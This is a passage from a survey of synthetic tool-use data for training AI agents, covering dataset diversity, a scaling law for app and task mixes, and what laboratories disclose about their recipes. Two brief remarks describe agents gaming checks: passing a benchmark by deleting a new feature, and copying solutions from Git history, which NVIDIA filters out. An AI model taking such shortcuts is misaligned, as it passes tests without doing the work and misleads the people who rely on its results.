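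Bugs from added features were spread more evenly over the categories, and training on 1,200 trajectories from these bugs gave scores about 2 points higher than training on roughly twice as many from other bug collections. But the changes are much larger than those behind ordinary bugs, adding 416 lines on average, compared with 6 for the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Because only the old tests count, an agent could presumably pass by deleting the new feature.

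Individual synthetic bugs can look real. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell the project's synthetic bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time. They recognized 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the synthetic ones. However, people who judge bugs one at a time can't notice when a dataset repeats the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

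## How diverse the data is and what diversity buys

Every example in a dataset can pass its checks even if thousands of them train the same skill. Developers can detect this repetition only by measuring the dataset as a whole, and they have fewer established methods for that than for checking correctness. Li and colleagues call the evaluation of diversity under-researched in their survey of agent environments.

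### What can vary

At least five things in a tool-use dataset can vary separately.

| What varies | A variation on Mara's request |
|---|---|
| Tools | She cancels a reservation at a library, which has different functions |
| Task | She asks the same shop to change a delivery address |
| Starting data | She makes the same request, but has twelve orders, two of them for headphones |
| User behavior | She gives her email address only when the agent asks |
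| Solution path | The agent searches for the order by product instead of listing all her orders |

A pipeline can easily increase one of these counts without increasing the others. Ten thousand rewordings of "please cancel the headphones" add ten thousand to the task count but no new tools or records.

### Ways to measure it

The simplest measure of diversity is a count, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset with one in which the agent could only search the web and open pages. Both datasets have 48,000 trajectories from the same teacher.

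| Number of different | Search-only data | DIVE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | 373 | 187 |
| Sets of available tools | 1 | 46,398 | 46,398 |
| Sequences of calls | 1,231 | 25,084 | 20 |
| Call graphs | 19,442 | 39,810 | 2 |

DIVE is twice as diverse as the search-only data when measured by call graphs, which record which calls depend on the results of others. It is 46,398 times as diverse when measured by the number of tool sets. The larger figure means little because DIVE's pipeline draws 15 to 50 tools at random for each task, so almost every task gets a new set, even when it closely resembles the previous task. The call graphs are closer to what a student model has to learn, although a language model inferred them.

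Coverage is the share of items on a known list that appear in the data. For example, SimSAT's trajectories use 1,058 of its 1,062 APIs. Coverage doesn't measure which tools appear together. *ToolSpace* (2026) argues that pipelines that multiply environments fix the possible tool combinations before they write any tasks. Its method links tools from different environments when they were called one after the other in recorded data.

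Developers use embeddings to find duplicates that differ in wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. A developer can choose a threshold, such as 0.85, and treat any pair above it as near-duplicates. The duplication rate depends on the threshold and the embedding model.

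*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also uses embeddings, but as a weaker kind of evidence. It plots the tools from its training and test domains in two dimensions and treats the gaps between the groups as a sign that the tests are new. The paper cites t-SNE, a common method for such plots. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbors together when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, but it doesn't preserve larger distances, so the width of a gap means very little. The plot also changes with the method's settings.

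Even exact distances would not settle the question, because tool descriptions contain many topic-specific words. `cancel_order` in a shop and `withdraw_application` on a job site may be far apart in the plot, yet an agent uses them in almost the same way: it looks up an identifier, checks the status and makes one call. The plot may therefore mainly separate topics. A more informative analysis would measure how close each test tool is to its nearest training tool in the original space, and compare the call graphs.

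### How SynthAPI builds apps and tasks

A developer has to change one kind of variety at a time to find out which kind helps. Szot and colleagues designed SynthAPI for this purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds each app in three steps, without internet access.

1. It writes a name, a description and a list of things a user can do in the app, such as applying a promo code to a shopping cart.
2. It writes Python definitions for every type of record the app needs, such as products, carts and orders.
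3. It writes the tools as Python functions. They can reach the database only through four functions that create, read, update and delete records, so the environment can log every operation.

The 64 apps are spread evenly over eight categories: shopping, music, productivity, finance, fitness, messaging, utilities and social. Together they have 10,472 APIs, of which 6,266 change data. The median app supports 81 user activities and has 144 APIs, compared with about 16 APIs per app in SimSAT.

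To create a task, the pipeline samples a few of an app's activities, usually two, and the model writes a short instruction that uses them. The prompt includes earlier instructions so the model can avoid repeating them. The model then writes the verifier and fills the database with the records the task requires. If the task is to buy a red mug, the shop needs a red mug and the user needs an account. Further batches of records, such as other orders on the same user's account, act as distractors and must not complete the task or make it impossible. The reference solution and the double test come last.

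GLM-5.2 is the teacher, and the students are Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An agent has to list the apps, list an app's tools and look up the documentation for the tools it wants to use, rather than starting with a list of 144 specifications. Because the agent looks tools up this way, the same student can work with a different set of tools in a test.

Four controls determine the composition of a training set:

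- $A$ is the number of apps.
- $T$ is the number of task instructions per app.
- $S$ is the number of different starting databases per instruction.
- $D$ is the number of batches of records in each database, including the necessary ones. With $D = 1$ there are no extra batches of distractors.

The number of training tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$. Raising $D$ makes each database more crowded without adding tasks. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different subsets of them.

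### Few apps win at small budgets

With few tasks, concentrating on a few apps worked best. For the 9B student, 8 apps gave the best results between 64 and 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Szot and colleagues suggest that a student improves faster at first when it trains repeatedly on the same tools and types of record, but that later there is little left to learn from only eight apps.

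Starting databases followed the same pattern. One database per instruction was best up to 512 tasks, two were best between 512 and 4,096, and four were best beyond that. So with a large budget, giving the student Mara's request again with a different order history helps more than writing another request. Distractors also mattered most at large budgets, where $D = 4$ did much better than $D = 1$ or $D = 2$.

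### The scaling law

Szot and colleagues combined these results in one formula for the expected score:

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\,\cdot\,\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}.$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The score $\hat P$ averages results on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI apps. Results on each test are scaled so that 0 is the student's score before training and 1 is the best score any trained model reached.

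The first factor is the ceiling, the score that the student would approach if the number of tasks per app grew without limit. The constant $c_0$ sets the ceiling's starting point. Each doubling of $A \cdot S \cdot D$ adds $c_A$ inside the function, so the ceiling rises less and less as it nears 1. The second factor is the share of the ceiling that the student has reached. It depends on $T$, where $b_0$ sets the starting point, $b_T$ the gain from each doubling of $T$, and $\nu$ the shape of the curve. All five constants are fitted to the trained models, separately for each student size.

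For the 9B student, the constants are $c_0 = -0.25$, $c_A = 0.236$, $b_0 = -0.41$, $b_T = 0.495$ and $\nu = 1.46$. With $S = 1$ and $D = 2$, they give these predictions:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The formula therefore reproduces the change from few apps to many. With 8 apps, increasing the number of tasks from 512 to 8,192 adds only 0.06, because the student is already close to its ceiling of 0.67.

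To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of the runs that used the least computation, then predicted the rest. Some of the predicted runs used up to 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The mean absolute error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a similar formula that used only the total number of tasks. Replacing the number of tasks with the number of tokens led to the same conclusion. The simpler formula must predict the same score for any two datasets of equal size, so the gap between the errors measures how much composition matters.

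The small error is a little less impressive than it looks, because large runs are probably near their ceilings, where scores change slowly. At three of the four sizes, the formula was more accurate on the held-out runs than on those used to fit it. The formula also can't predict that a student will beat the best model already trained, because neither factor can exceed 1.

The formula treats apps, databases and distractors as interchangeable, so doubling any of them raises the ceiling by the same amount. This keeps the formula compact, but it would be surprising if a model learned exactly as much from 64 apps with one database per task as from 16 apps with four. A developer can use the formula to choose between adding variety and adding instructions, but not to choose which kind of variety to add.

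### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues also compared two training sets of equal size, one with many instructions for each app and the other with more apps, databases and distractors. The predictions below are for the 9B student.

| | Many instructions | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Apps ($A$) | 32 | 64 |
| Instructions per app ($T$) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per instruction ($S$) | 1 | 4 |
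| Batches of records ($D$) | 2 | 4 |
| Total tasks ($A \cdot T \cdot S$) | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| $A \cdot S \cdot D$ | 64 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Predicted score | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The second set has a higher ceiling but makes less progress towards it. Some of its predicted advantage comes from having more distractors, and not only from how the tasks are allocated. With $D = 2$ in both sets, the second set's predicted score would be 0.81.

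The more varied set gave better results in every test and at every size. The table also includes BFCL's multi-turn tasks and ASTRA-Bench, which has 27 APIs and is unrelated to the *ASTRA* pipeline. Each cell gives the score for the set with many instructions, then the score for the more varied set.

| Test | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 39.3% → 47.0% | 56.5% → 58.2% | 78.6% → 81.0% |
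| AppWorld, challenge | 38.4% → 45.0% | 53.0% → 56.2% | 73.8% → 74.1% |
| BFCL multi-turn | 44.9% → 48.8% | 47.5% → 49.9% | 59.6% → 61.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.1% → 72.3% | 74.2% → 75.5% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 51.3% → 56.0% | 56.0% → 63.0% | 64.0% → 68.0% |

On AppWorld's challenge tasks, the advantage shrinks from 6.6 points at 4B to 3.2 at 9B and 0.3 at 27B. On the normal tasks it is still 2.4 points at 27B, but that is only about four of the 168 tasks. The 27B model may already be able to do most of what the extra variety trains. Before training, it scored 81.8% on the normal tasks and 80.2% on ASTRA-Bench, higher than after training on either set.

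The choice of recipe also matters less than whether the student is trained at all. Training with the worse recipe raised the 4B student's score on the challenge tasks from 14.7% to 38.4%, and the better recipe added another 6.6 points. Quantity still matters. When Szot and colleagues trained the same student on the full 458,752 tasks for four epochs, it reached 66.4%. That dataset uses the same 64 apps as the varied set, so the improvement came from more tasks and databases and from repeated training.

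### How far the law reaches

The law comes from one pipeline, and Szot and colleagues warn that it may not hold for others. They repeated one part of the analysis on SimSAT's data, with between 128 and 1,024 tasks from 8, 16 or 32 apps. Up to 512 tasks, 32 apps generally did worse than fewer apps, but at 1,024 tasks, 32 did better than 16. The trade-off between apps and tasks therefore also appears outside SynthAPI, although the crossover came at a smaller budget and nobody has fitted the full law to SimSAT's data.

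Two of the five kinds of variety are missing from SynthAPI. It has no simulated users, and its instructions leave the agent nothing to clarify, so the results don't show how many kinds of user a dataset needs. Solution paths hardly vary either, because one teacher solved all the tasks and the pipeline kept one trajectory per task. Every task also stays within a single app.

The tests used to fit the law are also close to the training data. One consists of apps from the same pipeline. The other is AppWorld, which has similar everyday apps, and SynthAPI imitates its style of interaction. The best mix could be different on tests less like the training data.

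### More domains, same number of examples

Lee and colleagues ran a simpler test with SimSAT. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,524 trajectories each time but varied the number of domains from 3 to 12. The combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench rose steadily with the number of domains, from 62.5% to 67.7%.

In Lee and colleagues' other results, the same model's scores average about 22% before training and 68% after training on the full dataset, weighted by the number of tasks in each test. If the combined score uses a similar weighting, training on three domains added about 40 points, and nine more domains added the five points above. Training on all the data instead of 3,524 trajectories then added almost nothing.

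Lee and colleagues added the domains in only one order. Their list includes productivity and document authoring, which resemble OfficeBench's tasks. If such domains came late in the order, the student may have improved because the data became more relevant to the tests, not because it became broader.

Tu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan found a similar trend with reinforcement learning. Their system, ScaleEnv, generates working code and databases from a domain's name, with about 50 tools per domain. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,024 tasks from 2, 4, 8 or 16 domains. The share of tasks the model solved at least once in four tries rose with each doubling of the number of domains and had not leveled off at 16, both on τ²-bench and on VitaBench, which covers deliveries, shops and travel.

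They also trained the model on two different groups of four domains to check whether the choice of domains mattered. Its average on VitaBench was 9.8% before training, 13.8% with one group and 13.3% with the other. The paper describes the groups as non-overlapping, but both include job seeking, so the similar scores are slightly weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter. The main model, trained on 16 domains, averaged 15.0%. Four domains were thus enough for about 70% of its gain, or possibly more if the main model also saw more tasks.

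*ScaleEnv* concludes that environmental diversity matters more than the number of tasks. Its domain experiment can't show this, because the number of tasks never changed.

Chen and colleagues varied both tool diversity and dataset size. Like Firefly, DIVE calls real tools first and then writes questions that the results answer. Its 373 tools cover general search, code execution, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. One comparison kept the dataset at 12,000 trajectories while increasing the number of tool domains from one to four. The other increased search-only data from 12,000 to 48,000 trajectories. Across nine outside benchmarks, the smaller varied datasets consistently gave better results than the larger uniform ones. With 48,000 trajectories each, DIVE's full dataset gave an average score of 32.2%, compared with 22.5% for the search-only data.

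The contrast is extreme, because two tools are about the fewest a dataset can have. Relevance may again explain part of the result, since three of the nine benchmarks are about finance or medicine. Another experiment, closer to the choice developers face, started with finance tools and grew the dataset to 48,000 trajectories in two ways. Drawing new combinations of the same finance tools helped for a while and then leveled off, whereas adding tools from other domains kept helping.

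Chen and colleagues also tried all 24 orders in which the four specialist domains can be added, a check that SimSAT's experiment lacked. Scores rose on average as domains were added, and the gain from reinforcement learning grew slightly, from 4.6 points with one domain to 5.6 with four. But the amount of data grew along with the number of domains. Final scores were similar across orders, as expected, because every order ends with the same four domains.

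DIVE's tools only retrieve and process information, while the tools in SynthAPI, SimSAT and ScaleEnv also change records. The advantage of breadth therefore appears with several kinds of tool and with both SFT and RL. The size of that advantage is much less certain, partly because "domain" and "app" mean different things in each project.

### One generator repeats itself

A pipeline can ask for variety and still not get it. Each request to a language model normally starts without any memory of earlier ones, so the model can return to the same few ideas without any sign that it has used them before. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured this outside tool use. They asked GPT-5-mini for five ideas at a time, 200 times over, and compared the last 50 batches with the first 50. Their collapse rate is

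$$C = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j \in E} \cos(e_i, e_j) > 0.85\Big],$$

where $E$ and $L$ are the early and late ideas, $e_i$ is the embedding of idea $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the late idea closely matches any early one. For exam questions in biology and computer science, the rate was 34%. For ideas about sustainable packaging it was only 4%, so the problem depends strongly on the subject.

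To fix this, their pipeline stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones that are too similar. It also lists recent ideas and overused themes in the next prompt, and discards ideas that the model itself rates as obvious. This brought the collapse rate to zero. The filter was bound to do well on this measure because both use a similarity threshold of 0.85, but the result also held with a different embedding model.

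Another of Lingo and Chhajer's measures, which combines how unexpected an idea is with how far it lies from earlier ones, ranks the methods differently. By the last batch, plain prompting kept 32.7% of its first-batch value and the full method kept 28.7%. They explain that plain prompting starts from a lower value, so it has less room to fall.

Generating more data turns up new ideas. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that about 1.1 million generated poems looked repetitive as a whole, but the rarer ones were remarkably varied. This could happen if, for example, a generator drew half of its tasks from 100 common ideas and the other half from 100,000 rare ones, with equal chances within each group.

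| Tasks generated | Different rare ideas | Average copies of each favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 4,900 | 50 |
| 100,000 | about 39,300 | 500 |

The number of different ideas keeps growing, but the same 100 ideas still make up half of the dataset. A developer who wants the rare ideas has to remove most of the repeats of common ones or steer the generator away from the ideas it produces most often.

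The favorites may come from the model's training. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines stories by language models, including one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and traces a case of such repetition to training documents. If training data is the cause, adding a second generator trained on different data might increase diversity more than sending further requests to the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes the trained model more fragile than using many.

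SynthAPI may have the same problem in tool use. With 1,024 tasks for an app, the pipeline would sample each of the 81 activities in a typical app about 25 times, yet the tasks used a median of only 51% of the app's tools. Szot and colleagues take this as a sign that the apps are rich enough not to be exhausted. It could also mean that the generator and the teacher kept using the same half of the tools. SimSAT, whose prompts list the least-used APIs, used nearly all of its tools, although its smaller apps made that easier.

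DIVE counters repetition a different way, by giving the generator a specific starting point for each task. It uses about 5,000 names per domain, extracted from sources such as Wikipedia and medical literature. A task that must involve the cancer drug erlotinib is less likely than a task about "medicine" to resemble the previous one.

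## What laboratories disclose about their recipes

Most of the pipelines discussed so far come from papers written to describe a dataset. A technical report on a large general model has to cover much more, from architecture to safety tests, so the agent data may get only a page or two. Laboratories' disclosures about that data range from a few counts to the complete pipeline code.

### Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes the five-step pipeline that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to generate tool-use data for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters.

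1. Moonshot collects specifications of more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub. Language models invent over 20,000 others by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading or robot control, into narrower domains and writing tools for each.
2. The pipeline creates thousands of agents by pairing different system prompts (an agent's standing instructions) with different sets of tools.
3. For each agent, it generates tasks that range from simple to complex. Each task has a rubric with the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and some checkpoints.
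4. The agent attempts the task in a conversation with a simulated user, who has a persona and a style of writing. A tool simulator answers the calls.
5. A judge compares the trajectory with the rubric, and the pipeline keeps it only if it meets the criteria.

For Mara's request, the pipeline might combine a customer-service prompt with the shop's three tools. The rubric would require the agent to look up her orders and cancel the headphones but not the lamp.

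The simulator keeps a state and updates it after every call. It also deliberately varies its results, and some calls fail or only partly succeed. For example, `cancel_order` might time out after the cancellation has gone through, and the agent would have to list the orders again before retrying. Moonshot doesn't explain whether the state is a database, a summary or, as in SimSAT, the earlier calls. This matters for judging the data because Lee and colleagues found that errors were most common in reads that depend on an earlier write.

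The real MCP tools in this pipeline have real specifications, but the simulator apparently generates their responses. Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, so for coding and software engineering it runs the agent's code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, and uses the project's tests to check whether the agent succeeded.

Moonshot calls the resulting interactions "verifiably correct". That description suits the coding tasks better than the simulated ones, where a language model judges whether a trajectory meets its rubric. The account of the pipeline gives no error rate for this judge.

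The evidence of diversity is also weaker than it looks. Moonshot concludes from t-SNE plots of tool embeddings that the real and invented tools cover complementary regions. These plots have the same weakness as ScaleEnv's, and they show the two groups separately, with different axes. Positions in the two plots can't be compared unless a single t-SNE run placed both groups.

### The figures missing from Kimi K2's recipe

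Moonshot says it generated "tens of thousands" of training examples. The collection has more than 23,000 tools, so there could be only a few examples for each.

The description gives no yield. If Moonshot kept 50,000 trajectories at the yields of SimSAT's two runs, it would have had to generate about 255,000 to 350,000 tasks. At the 84% yield of APIGen's best generator, it would have needed only about 60,000. The number of examples is therefore weak evidence of what the data cost or how strict the filter was.

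Moonshot's Kimi K2 report includes no test in which Moonshot trained the model without the synthetic tool-use trajectories. Moonshot says the data significantly improved tool use, and the finished model scored 66.1 on τ²-bench and 76.5 on ACEBench. But the model had also gone through RL in real and synthetic environments, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the trajectories. The ACEBench score is even less reliable as evidence because Moonshot's pipeline took inspiration from the way ACEBench's developers generated their data, so the training examples may resemble the test.

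For RL on software tasks, Moonshot turned GitHub issues and pull requests into environments with tests, and ran more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. It also trained a judge that checks each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the context doesn't support. Such a judge could catch the invented promises that Mohammadi's step-checking judge mostly missed, but Moonshot's description of its judge doesn't include the judge's accuracy.

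### What other laboratories add

Upstage gives more exact counts for Solar Open. Besides the multi-turn conversations described earlier, it used a second simulator to generate 161,608 single-task samples with about 1.3 billion tokens. Easy tasks need one tool and have some constraints, medium ones need several tools that depend on each other, and hard ones add branching and recovery from errors. The two simulators together produced 338,983 samples and about 4.3 billion tokens. Upstage expanded its tools from specifications in existing training datasets, but doesn't say how many tools it had or name the teacher model.

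The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou combines separately trained skills. Kuaishou trains five expert models, for software engineering, web coding, terminal work, web search and general tasks, each with its own SFT and RL. It then merges their skills through on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the experts assign to the tokens it wrote. The company's infrastructure runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

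Moonshot's later models moved further towards RL and towards several agents working together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents a system that divides a complex task into parts and runs agents on them in parallel. Its successor, Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report, and tools for running agents at scale. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot did not release the training datasets, so others can't reproduce the model from scratch.

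The newsletter codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's agentic RL used 51 million sandboxes. The number of different tasks was probably much smaller, because RL attempts each task repeatedly. If every attempt had its own sandbox and each group consisted of 16 attempts at one task, there would have been about 3.2 million groups. If training returned to each task ten times, there would have been about 320,000 different tasks.

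*K2-Horizon* (2026) discloses much more. It describes six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The models are unrelated to Kimi K2. The university published 380 checkpoints (saved versions of the models), the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of data.

The five published datasets that make up those 21.6 terabytes are all for pretraining. For the later stages, which use most of the agent trajectories, developers can regenerate the data with the published pipelines. Access to the pipelines makes the method easier to inspect than Moonshot's, but a second run wouldn't necessarily produce the same trajectories, because teacher models generate text partly at random and any live service a pipeline calls may have changed.

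The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model also reversed the usual order, in which an SFT cold start comes before RL. They first used RL to train separate experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions or declining to answer. They then merged the experts' weights, tested the merged model, and used SFT to fill gaps such as unfamiliar harness formats.

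### Three recipes side by side

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data that NVIDIA used to mid-train its Nemotron 3.5 models, before SFT. The recipe is a useful comparison because it includes a test without the trajectories. In the table, "not disclosed" means the main description of the data doesn't give the item.

| | Kimi K2 | Solar Open | Nemotron 3.5 |
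|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3,000+ real, 20,000+ invented | Number not disclosed | Number not disclosed |
| Environments | Tool simulator, and sandboxes for code | Two simulation pipelines | Software, terminal, search and general tools, in more than ten harnesses |
| Trajectories | "Tens of thousands" | 338,983 | Over 1 million |
| Tokens | Not disclosed | About 4.3 billion | 39.4 billion |
| Teacher | Not disclosed for these trajectories | Not disclosed | Several, not named |
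| Judge | A language model with a rubric, not named | Not disclosed | Filters for shortcuts and faulty interactions, judge not disclosed |
| Yield | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Stage | SFT | SFT | Mid-training |

None of the three discloses a yield, so outsiders cannot compare how selective they were. The counts also measure different things. NVIDIA's million trajectories come from about 500,000 distinct requests, so the teachers attempted each request about twice on average. The trajectories average up to 39,000 tokens and 30 tool calls. Upstage's shorter samples have about 8,000 tokens.

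### Which public datasets reach a million

The public datasets described in earlier sections also count different items.

| Dataset | Size | One item |
|---|---|---|
| TOUCAN | 1,527,259 | Trajectory with real MCP tools |
| AgentInstruct, released part | About 1,000,000 | Prompt and response, many of them unrelated to tools |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 264,000 | Example of terminal work |
| CoderForge-Preview | 258,134 | Attempt at a software task |
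| ToolLLM | 126,486 | Request with a solution |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 100,000 | Trajectory, mainly terminal and software work |
| APIGen | About 60,000 | Request with independent calls |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Software task, without an attempt |
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | Conversation with tool calls |

Only TOUCAN contains more than a million tool-use trajectories, and its developers trained their own models on less than a tenth of them. CoderForge-Preview covers only about 51,000 tasks, with five attempts per task.

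*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, gives a large count from an early stage of its pipeline. Its developers created more than one million task instances, using selected trajectories as examples of behavior and pretraining documents as sources of new subjects. They then ran an agent on each task and kept only the valid, complete trajectories, so the number kept could be much smaller than a million.

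### Why laboratories put trajectories in mid-training

Singhal and colleagues give two reasons for adding trajectories before SFT. The first is that pretraining handles them badly. Pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions, and the context window is usually 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. An 8,000-token window would split a 39,000-token trajectory into five pieces. In a long version of Mara's conversation, the piece with the cancellation might not include her request to keep the lamp. Pretraining also usually has no loss mask, so the student would learn to predict tool results.

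The second reason is that a very long SFT stage can reduce what a model later gains from RL. Other researchers have found this, and Singhal and colleagues saw it in their own training. Moving some of the learning into mid-training could keep SFT short. Singhal and colleagues tested this with only one short RL run, so their results support the first reason better than the second.

Singhal and colleagues' mid-training lets the model read 256,000 tokens at once. Only 10% of the tokens come from agent trajectories. About 41% come from pull requests with their surrounding code, 20% from whole repositories, and another 20% from pretraining data, repeated so that the model doesn't forget it. The rest come from file changes, build logs and other long documents. The team keeps the share of trajectories low because a mixture made mostly of them would amount to a longer SFT stage.

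NVIDIA reserves its best trajectories for SFT and uses the rest for mid-training, including trajectories from older teacher models and trajectories for tasks that don't suit the later stages. It still filters out unfinished attempts, malformed calls, repetitive file searches, and solutions that the agent found in the Git history or on the internet.

Other laboratories also report large mid-training stages, but often without this detail. According to Singhal and colleagues, GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, but the details of the recipe are unpublished. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training used trillions of tokens, 600 billion of them from repositories in 370 programming languages. Its report suggests combining pull requests with agent trajectories but doesn't explain exactly how.

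### Testing mid-training without trajectories

Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens each, one with trajectories in the data and one without. They then ran the same 100-billion-token SFT on both copies and on a third that had skipped mid-training.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
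|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without trajectories | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With trajectories | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trajectories account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained, although they made up a small part of the data. The later SFT also focused on agent tasks, but it didn't make the earlier trajectories redundant. However, each version comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

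The trajectories made a much larger difference when the model worked in harnesses other than OpenHands, which was used for the main software tests. The next table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Harness | No mid-training | Without trajectories | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
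| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

The trajectories raised the average score on the five other harnesses from 47.8% to 59.0%. They came from more than ten harnesses, including OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code, so the model may have learned how different programs present tools and accept calls, rather than becoming much better at fixing bugs. All six rows test the same three trained models, so they are not six independent experiments. It is also unknown whether the variety of harnesses mattered, because there was no comparison with trajectories from a single harness.

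The experiment doesn't show that mid-training is the best place for trajectories either, because Singhal and colleagues never used the same tokens for a longer SFT stage instead. The comparison therefore doesn't settle where a laboratory with a limited number of trajectories should use them.

The full recipe also helped a larger, 120-billion-parameter model less consistently. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and the same SFT, its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its scores fell from 69.0% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 53.9% to 51.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Singhal and colleagues don't consider these falls a consistent effect, because the scores didn't fall after a shorter SFT stage.

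### How much trajectory data, and in what form

Results from other laboratories also support using some agent data before SFT. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model that went through agentic mid-training and then a short SFT stage with 5 billion tokens. It scored over 6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and 4 points higher on GAIA, than models without agentic mid-training. But performance on code and tools got worse when the developers repeated the tool-use trajectories more often, so repeating a limited set of trajectories is a poor substitute for adding new ones.

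*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) tested whether it helps to keep long episodes complete. One version of its model, AgentFounder, was trained in a single stage, in which some agent data was too long for the context. Another added a second stage for the long data. With 50 billion training tokens, the two-stage version scored 35.5% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 31.4% for the one-stage version. On GAIA, it scored 72.8%, compared with 69.9%. The developers attribute the gains to complete trajectories, but the second stage also gave the model practice with longer contexts.

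Laboratories can also rewrite trajectories before using them. *TrajLong* (2026) turned search and coding trajectories into examples that train particular skills. With the same number of mid-training tokens and the same SFT, these examples outperformed raw trajectories, with or without a loss mask, on all seven benchmarks. Raw trajectories without a mask scored 0.5 to 2.7 points lower. Among the raw trajectories, search data did better on some benchmarks and coding data on others, including both software benchmarks.

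Singhal and colleagues got much better results when they masked tool results so that the mid-training loss ignored them. With an earlier version of their SFT recipe, the model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the mask and 27.5% without it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues had found only small and mixed differences when they removed the mask during SFT. Tool results in software work can include whole files and long logs, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting them uses capacity the model needs for its own actions.

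Laboratories don't agree on how to measure progress during mid-training. *IQuest-Q1* uses bits per byte, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, on agent trajectories it hasn't seen. This takes much less compute than running an agent. Singhal and colleagues found that such measures improved during mid-training but didn't track results after SFT closely enough to be useful for choosing between recipes. They preferred to give each version a short SFT stage and test it as an agent.

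### Undisclosed teachers

When a report doesn't name the teacher model, outsiders can't tell whether a good result came from the tasks, the filters or a strong teacher's solutions. This is one of the more important gaps in these recipes, because the choice of teacher can affect both the student's scores and its behavior.

Moonshot writes in *Kimi K2* that it used its earlier model K1.5 and other in-house expert models to generate answers for SFT. It doesn't specify which of them, if any, played the agent in the tool-use pipeline. Upstage says it used only open models to generate its synthetic pretraining data, partly for licensing reasons, but doesn't say the same of its agent simulations. NVIDIA mentions earlier teacher models and a contribution from the company Perplexity.

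Readers can't identify the teacher from the harness alone. NVIDIA's corpus contains trajectories from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but developers can run other models in these programs, as NVIDIA did when it tested Nemotron. A student that has learned Claude Code's format may therefore never have trained on Claude's output.

This limits what anyone can conclude if one laboratory claims that a rival extracted agent trajectories from its model. The accuser might have records of unusual accounts and requests, but these would show only that somebody obtained the outputs, not that the outputs passed a filter and entered a training set. The rival's report couldn't refute the claim either if it doesn't name the teacher models. Someone would have to compare the accuser's records with the rival's training data, and outsiders normally have access to neither.

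### What an outsider can establish

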